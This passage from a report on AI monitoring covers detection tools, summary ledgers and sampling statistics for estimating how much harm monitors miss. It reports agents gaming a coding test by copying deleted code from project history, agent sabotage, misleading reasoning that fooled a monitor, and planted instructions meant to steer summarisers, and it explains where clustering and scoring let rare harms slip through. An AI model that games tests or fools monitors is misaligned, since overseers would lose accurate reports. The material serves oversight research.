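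Hodoscope looks for behaviour that nobody has described yet. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, start from the idea that misbehaviour is often much more common in one group of runs than in others. A model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, without the names of files or programs. The software embeds the summaries, places them on a map, and compares how densely each group occupies each point:

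difference at a point = density of this group − average density of the other groups

Reviewers start where the difference is largest. On Commit0, a programming test in which agents have to rewrite deleted code, Hodoscope showed that one model made unusually heavy use of the project's stored history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the organisers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and the scores of four others fell too.

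A flag-based monitor could easily have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick in another programming test, the model labelled the command "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the trick. Unlike buying explosive precursors, reading a project's history looks harmful only to someone who knows the rules of the test.

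The next table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to examine, on average, before reaching a clear case of misbehaviour:

| Test | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

Summaries help here because they remove details that would otherwise make actions cluster by project instead of by behaviour. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a company's report on its own tool, describes a cheaper method that embeds each step directly, so no language model has to read every run. The report acknowledges that long blocks of code make the steps hard to cluster.

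The task would be harder in practice than Zhong and colleagues' figures suggest. They counted only actions from the group already known to misbehave, whereas a reviewer checking five models would have to look through each one's list. The misbehaviour was also common, making up about 1% of actions in the relevant ImpossibleBench group and 2% in the SWE-bench group, far above the ten in a million of the earlier example. Hodoscope also needs a comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage if all groups misbehave equally often.

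### Do summaries keep what matters?

Yang and colleagues' ledgers worked well when the model writing them knew which violations to look for. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested ledgers written without that knowledge. A model with 12 billion parameters turned each of 900 stored agent runs into a factual account of about 1,100 tokens. A second copy of the model later received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, and judged the run from the account alone. For comparison, the same model also judged the full transcripts.

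| What the model had to detect | AUROC with the account | AUROC with the full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden action (SHADE-Arena) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| A violation that depends on several facts (SHADE-Arena) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| One forbidden action, described without tool names (customer service) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Sabotage by an agent operating a computer | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The short accounts did about as well as the full transcripts or better on all eight sets of rules in the main test, and significantly better on four. They can't contain more information than the originals, so the advantage must come from how the second model uses the text. The difference was no longer significant when the model reading full transcripts listed the relevant actions first. Reusing the accounts also saved tokens. Checking a SHADE-Arena run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including those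 used to write the account, compared with 240,000 for rereading the transcript each time.

The method fails in the computer-use runs (last row), where most of the evidence was in file contents and command output that the writer had left out. The accounts also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as a ban on sharing someone's private information. In a third set of runs, both the user and the agent could operate tools, and the accounts often did not record which of them had acted, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

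Small details were lost even when the accounts worked well overall. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount of money or a file. The narrative accounts gave that detail alongside the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for a format in which the model filled in fixed headings. In one case, the fixed-heading format reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount, which a later rule on spending would have needed.

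These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 98%, because Anthropic's raters assessed whether a summary was complete enough to judge harm, and raters can assess that only for harms they think of. For example, a summary may omit a misspelled payment address that seems unimportant before anyone discovers that attackers are using such addresses. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original transcripts.

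### Rare cases inside large clusters

Clustering can hide a harmful conversation even if its summary is accurate. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, including those that fit none of them well. Suppose a developer sorts a million conversations into 1,000 clusters of equal size, and ten harmful ones end up together in a cluster of otherwise harmless programming questions. They make up 1% of that cluster. If a model writes the cluster's title from 50 random members, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten. For a single harmful conversation, that chance is 95%. Even if the sample contains one, the title may not reflect it, because the model's task is to describe what the members have in common.

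Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Some clustering methods leave unusual cases out of the clusters. For example, *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, which labels outliers as noise. Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to rank actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. On SWE-bench, the first clear misbehaviour came 87th on average, later than in random order, even though they chose the settings that worked best for HDBSCAN.

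A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a score for each conversation, so that an analyst can open the highest-scoring conversations in every cluster, however harmless the cluster's title. This finds a rare case only if the monitor scored it as at least slightly unusual.

### Misleading text in the original

Summarisers read text written by the people and agents they monitor. A user can plant instructions telling the summariser to describe the activity as harmless, and Anthropic withholds its exact prompt to make such attacks harder. An agent can also mislead a summariser unintentionally, by wrongly explaining its own actions. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, an agent followed an instruction to overheat a computer until it shut down. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning mistook the run for a legitimate stress test, but flagged the same commands when shown them without the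 reasoning. Such cases were rare, and the monitors generally did better with the reasoning than without it.

The error is harder to notice in a summary. A person reading the transcript can compare the agent's explanation with its commands, but a summary line such as "tested the system under load" merges the two. Hodoscope's summaries carry this risk because they include the likely reason for each action. A summariser can reduce the risk by relying on what happened instead of what the agent wrote. The summariser in *When Actions Go Off-Task* uses the screen before an action, the action and the screen afterwards. This removes the agent's explanations, but a web page on the screen can still contain misleading text.

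Nagarajan and colleagues told the model judging their accounts to ignore any instructions inside them. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the account, so it is unknown how well the method would work against such agents.

### What citations and spot checks can correct

Anthropic addresses these errors by letting reviewers return to the original interactions. Citations work well against invented or exaggerated claims. If a usage summary describes a click farm, the reviewer can open the cited interactions and check for the clicks. Tools for agents' transcripts offer the same kind of check. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, for instance, numbers the messages so that a model can link each finding to a specific message.

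Citations don't reveal what a summary omits, because they lead only to interactions that the summariser selected as representative. The random sample of other prompts is meant to cover this gap, but it works best when harm is frequent. If ten of an account's 300 interactions are harmful and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of seeing at least one harmful interaction is about 50%. If only one is harmful, the chance falls to about 7%. Anthropic's reviewers also took these samples only from accounts whose summaries already looked suspicious, so the samples could reveal more about a known problem but could not expose an account whose summary wrongly made it look harmless.

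Software can check for some omissions without using reviewers' time. Nagarajan and colleagues used a script to extract labels from the logs. A developer could also extract every payment, recipient and deleted file and count how many appear in the summaries, or plant harmful details in ordinary transcripts and measure how many remain after each round of summarising. In 2025 Anthropic said it was working on automated measures of summary quality. Tests of this kind would also cover the usage summaries, for which Anthropic has published no error rate. They would measure only the kinds of detail that someone thought to include.

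## Dividing a fixed number of human reviews between flagged and unflagged events

To find losses that nobody thought to test for, people have to read some transcripts that no monitor or summary picked out, which leaves them less time for flagged ones.

### Why flagged events can't reveal the miss rate

If a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 events and reviewers find that 20 of the flagged events are harmful, its precision is 20%. Its recall could be anywhere from 100%, if none of the 9,900 unflagged events are harmful, to 2% if 980 of them are.

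The reviewers draw 330 of the 9,900 unflagged events at random and find one that is harmful. Each sampled event stands for 30, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 30 harmful events. It caught 20, so its estimated recall is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

An estimate based on one case is very uncertain. If the monitor missed 30 events, there was a 36% chance that the sample would contain none of them and the reviewers would estimate recall at 100%. There was a 26% chance that it would contain two or more, and they would estimate recall at 25% or lower. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from 1 to about 165, so recall could be from 11% to 95%. If the reviewers read 3,300 unflagged events and found ten harmful ones, they would still estimate recall at 40%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 29% to 54%.

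Medical researchers call the underlying problem *verification bias*. To evaluate a quick test for a disease, they compare its results with those of a more reliable reference test. When the reference test is expensive or invasive, doctors may give it mainly to patients whose quick test was positive. If the researchers count only the patients who had both tests, they overestimate the share of cases that the quick test catches. In the monitoring example, the same mistake would be to divide the 20 harmful events that the monitor flagged by the 21 that people found, which gives a recall of 95%.

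Begg and Greenes published an early correction in 1983. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, it uses the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for those with positive and negative results. Applying each share to everyone with that result gives an estimate for all patients. For a monitor, the corrected figure is

recall = (*F* × *h*₁) / (*F* × *h*₁ + *U* × *h*₂)

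where *F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged events, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the harmful shares that reviewers found in each group. With 100 flagged events at 20% and 9,900 unflagged ones at 1 in 330, this gives 40%.

The correction assumes that the quick test's result alone determines who gets the reference test. If doctors also take symptoms into account, the shares can be wrong. A developer would have this problem if most of the unflagged transcripts its staff read were ones that users had complained about. Those would probably contain more harm than the rest, so the estimate of recall would be too low.

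*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking labels assigned by language models, explains why false alarms are much easier to measure than misses. The flagged group is small, so a sample of it quickly shows how many flags are wrong, while the misses are scattered through a much larger group. In the paper's example, 13% of postings had the feature of interest and the model missed 55% of those. Even at that miss rate, a random sample of 250 postings contained only about 18 misses.

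### What a clean audit can rule out

If reviewers read *n* random transcripts and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is the *q* that solves (1 − *q*)^*n* = 5%, or about 3/*n* for large *n*.

| Random reviews with no harm found | Time needed at 50 a week | Upper limit on harmful share | Harmful transcripts per million, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 week | 5.8% | 58,000 |
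| 2,600 | 1 year | 0.12% | 1,150 |
| 30,000 | 11.5 years | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 115 years | 0.001% | 10 |

A team could use all its reviews on random transcripts for a year, find nothing harmful, and still have more than 1,000 harmful transcripts per million. For a developer with 50 million transcripts a week, that would be nearly 60,000 a week. The limits hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. If they recognise 70%, the limit after a year rises to about 1,650 per million.

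Random reading is much better at detecting common failures than rare ones. If a faulty environment leads one agent in 20 to cheat, 50 random transcripts have a 92% chance of including at least one instance of cheating. A developer that has just changed its monitor or added a new kind of traffic might learn a lot in the first week of random reading but very little in the fiftieth week.

### Drawing more heavily from risky transcripts

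Reviewers find more harm if they draw more often from transcripts with high scores. The sample then no longer represents the whole stream, but the developer can correct for that by weighting each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson published the general form of this estimate in 1952:

estimated number of harmful transcripts = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/πₖ

Each harmful transcript that reviewers find adds 1/π to the estimated total, where π is that transcript's chance of being selected for review. Suppose reviewers read 40 of the 10,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold and 10 of the 980,000 that scored lower. A harmful transcript from the upper band had a 1 in 250 chance of selection, so it counts as 250, while one from the lower band counts as 98,000.

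The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every transcript has some chance of selection. A single week's estimate can still be far off. If the lower band contains ten harmful transcripts, the team will almost always find none and estimate zero, but in rare weeks it will find one and estimate 98,000.

Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by its risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that every viewed item has some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the scores raised the share of violating items in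 the sample 6- to 11-fold for the same number of labels.

Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights.

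An AI developer could replace the number of views with a measure of what an agent can damage. Reviewers would then be more likely to check a run with access to sensitive machines than an equally suspicious run in a sealed environment.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) add a safeguard against bad scores. They divide the stream into groups, fix the number of reviews for each, and use the scores only when sampling within a group. In a test on breast cancer data with 50 labels, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method was as precise as random sampling with about 82 labels. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, the combined method was as precise as random sampling with roughly 900. On a second set of digits, sampling by score alone was better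 than the combined method. The error rates in these tests ranged from 0.44% to 19%, so the gains may not carry over to harms that occur ten times in a million.

### Letting a stronger model read first

A developer can also have a stronger model than the usual monitor read a large random sample of unflagged transcripts, then have people check some of what it finds.

Suppose 100 of a million unflagged transcripts are harmful. The stronger model reads a random 100,000, which would cost $1,000 at one cent each. The sample contains about ten harmful transcripts. If the model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags nine of them along with 100 harmless ones. Reviewers read 50 of these 109 at random and find about four that are harmful. Scaling up for the unread flags, the size of the sample and the model's recall gives an estimate of 97 missed transcripts:

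4 × (109/50) × 10 / 0.9 ≈ 97

The interval is still wide because there are four cases. But 50 transcripts drawn uniformly from the same million would have had a 0.5% chance of including at least one harmful transcript.

The developer can't skip human review and simply report the model's flag count, because most of the flags are false. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. In the example above, harm is ten times rarer, and the model's 109 flags overstate the number of harmful transcripts elevenfold. A standard correction subtracts the expected false positives, but it requires a very precise estimate of the false positive rate. A developer that estimated the rate at 0.11% instead of 0.10% would calculate a negative number of harmful transcripts.

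*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a related problem when language models label online conversations. The models' errors followed the structure of the conversations and created patterns that human labels did not support. Correcting for known error rates did not remove these patterns. The paper recommends using the model to choose which comments people label and basing the result on the human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also treats the model's ratings as an aid to human rating, and shows that a study is more efficient if people rate more of the kinds of item on which the model's ratings are hard to predict. For a monitor, these might be transcripts from a new tool or in a language it handles badly.

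A two-step audit still misses whatever the stronger model misses. The 90% recall in the calculation is itself an estimate, and checking it requires people to read some of the transcripts the model cleared. Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations had two steps, but the counts that The Next Web reports include no cleared conversations that staff then read, so they don't show what Claude Sonnet 5 missed.

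### One way to spend 50 reviews

Suppose a developer ranks a million transcripts from one week by score. If the team reads the top 50, it finds seven harmful ones, five in the top 25 and two in the next 25. The alternative below uses half of the 50 reviews on the top of the list.

| Reviews | Chosen from | What the developer gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | The highest scores | Five harmful transcripts a week to act on | Any knowledge of what scored lower |
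| 10 | Random draws from the next 5,000 | An estimate of how much harm falls just short of review | Harm that the monitor scored low |
| 10 | Clusters that did not exist the week before | A chance to notice harms that nobody specified | Single rare cases, and a sample fit for estimates |
| 5 | Random draws from everything else | A check on traffic that no other method selects | Almost any prospect of finding rare harm |

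The team misses two harmful transcripts a week, or about 100 a year, that it would otherwise have found. The benefit comes mostly from the borderline draws. If 100 of the 5,000 borderline transcripts are harmful each week, reviewers will find about ten in a year. Each counts as 500 in its own week, so the estimate is about 96 harmful borderline transcripts a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 177. A team that read only the top 50 would find 364 harmful transcripts a year and not know that about 5,000 more had scored slightly lower. The developer can use the estimate to justify paying for a better second stage or more reviewers.

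The ten cluster reviews could cover two transcripts from each of five new clusters. Analysts choose these clusters because they look interesting, so the findings shouldn't go into the estimate of total harm. The purpose of these reviews is to find problems like the keyword spam that Clio revealed, which might never appear at the top of a ranking by score.

The five random draws are the weakest part of the plan. Even if every draw for a year were clean, the lowest-scoring group could still contain as many as about 11,000 harmful transcripts a week. The developer would do better to have a stronger model read 100,000 transcripts from that group each week and send reviewers four of the transcripts it flags, chosen at random. If the group contained 100 harmful transcripts a week and the model performed as in the previous example, reviewers would find about 17 a year, compared with about one every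 38 years from five uniform draws a week. The fifth review could remain a uniform draw, as a small check on both models.

No fixed split suits every developer. A developer that would not change its threshold or filters whatever the audit found should spend all its reviews on the top of the queue. During an active incident, all 50 reviews should probably go there too. But a developer with a very imprecise queue loses little by moving some reviews elsewhere. At a precision of 0.09%, as in the earlier example, moving 25 of the 50 reviews out of the queue means finding one fewer harmful transcript there about every 44 weeks.

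### Planted cases and random audits

Planted test cases avoid the problem of rarity because the developer chooses how many to plant. A random audit would take many years to find as many real cases as a developer can plant in a day.

GovAI cautions that planted attacks may not resemble real ones. Medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately have a similar problem. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a university course text, warns that the patients in such studies tend to have more clear-cut conditions than those seen in ordinary practice, which is known as spectrum bias. It adds that these studies can't show how common the disease is, because the researchers chose how many sick people to include. Likewise, a monitor's 95% catch rate on planted attacks doesn't show how many real attacks it misses, which could be one a year or thousands.

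Unlike planted cases, random audits draw on real activity, including harms nobody would have thought to plant. They can also show how common a harm is, if it is common enough to find. But if an audit finds no harm, either the transcripts were harmless or the reviewers failed to recognise the harm. Mixing a few planted cases into the random sample helps to tell which.

Planted cases and borderline draws are most useful together. Suppose the pipeline catches 80% of planted cases, and reviewers find five harmful transcripts a week. The developer would expect to be missing about one a week. If the estimate from the borderline draws is 96 missed a week, the planted cases were probably much more blatant than the real ones, and the developer can model harder tests on the real misses.

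### Audits at Anthropic, on platforms and in banks

Anthropic staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings where Claude models score other Claude models, such as the monitoring of training. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't use the models' scores. Anthropic reports that they did not find many important misses or any sign that a model had deliberately tampered with scores.

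This is better evidence than reading only high-scoring transcripts, but Anthropic gives no counts, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the miss rate from it. If staff read six transcripts an hour for 30 hours and chose a third of them at random, 60 were random, and finding no misses among those would only have ruled out a miss rate above about 5%. The text searches can't help set such a limit. This reading was also separate from the weekly review of 50 transcripts from internal use.

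Online platforms routinely audit random samples of views. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the share of views that go to violating content by having people label a sample, drawn more heavily from where violations are more likely. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar measure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, for which reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. Facebook (2019) said it wanted a measure that includes content nobody detected or reported, because such content sometimes exposes people to more harm than slow removal does.

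These companies work with far larger samples than 50 a week. Meta's explanation gives the example of a prevalence between 0.18% and 0.20%. A simple random sample would have to include about 730,000 views to give a range that narrow, although sampling risky areas more heavily reduces the number. For very rare violations, Meta can publish only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. Establishing that limit takes a random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations, which would take a team almost three years to review at 50 a week.

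Banks check unflagged activity in a way that takes less work. To detect money laundering, they set thresholds for suspicious transactions, such as an amount or a number of transfers. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* lists below-the-line testing as one of two manual methods for deciding whether a threshold needs to change. Staff look for suspicious activity among cases that did not trigger an alert. The sample comes from activity that fell just under the cutoff, according to *What is Below-the-line testing?*, a page by Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software.

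A below-the-line test is therefore equivalent to the ten borderline reviews without the five random ones. It can show that a threshold is slightly too high, but it won't find someone who moves money in a way that no rule measures, just as borderline reviews won't find a harm that the monitor scores near zero.

US bank examiners test transactions both above and below the threshold for flagging. Regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions whose test results depended on the staff available instead of on effective testing, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019). An AI developer that sets its threshold to flag exactly 50 transcripts a week is also letting staffing determine what counts as suspicious. That may be unavoidable with millions of transcripts, but it is a good reason to test transcripts below the threshold too.

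### Is it worth reading people's unflagged conversations?

In a random audit, strangers read the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion. If ten transcripts in a million are harmful, reviewers would read about 100,000 conversations for each harmful one they found. They would also learn little from the other 99,999, as the upper limits show. The objection that uniform audits of customers' chats invade privacy for little yield seems largely right.

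This objection is weaker against the mixed plan. The team reads 50 transcripts a week under either plan. Of the top 50 flagged transcripts, 43 were harmless, and the mixed plan raises that number only to about 45. Some of the people affected are different, though. Something in the 43 conversations led the monitor to flag them, while people whose conversations are drawn at random did nothing to attract attention.

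Pinterest limits the intrusion in several ways. A language model does most of the labelling, and trained staff check a subsample. The model receives the content and its metadata but not users' identities. Pinterest also limits who can see the samples and how long they are kept, and it never uses the labels to act against a user. An AI developer could adopt most of these rules, but the last would be hard to follow, because staff who came across a credible plan for an attack could hardly ignore it.

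The platforms are a poor precedent on privacy. Meta leaves private conversations on Messenger and Instagram out of its figures, so most of what its reviewers read was already visible to other people. Nearly all chatbot conversations are private, so a developer would have almost no customer traffic to audit unless it went further than Meta and included them.

As with linking events and keeping logs, the objection hardly applies to a developer's own agents, evaluations and training runs. Looking beyond the first selection has also helped there, since the fourth of Anthropic's unauthorised-access incidents was in a set of transcripts that its original search had missed. A developer could take most of its random sample from this traffic. For customers' chats, it could have a model read them first and have people open only a small part of what the model selects, plus a few random conversations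 with identifying details removed. It would then know less about harm in customers' chats than about harm by its own agents, and should say so when it publishes an estimate.
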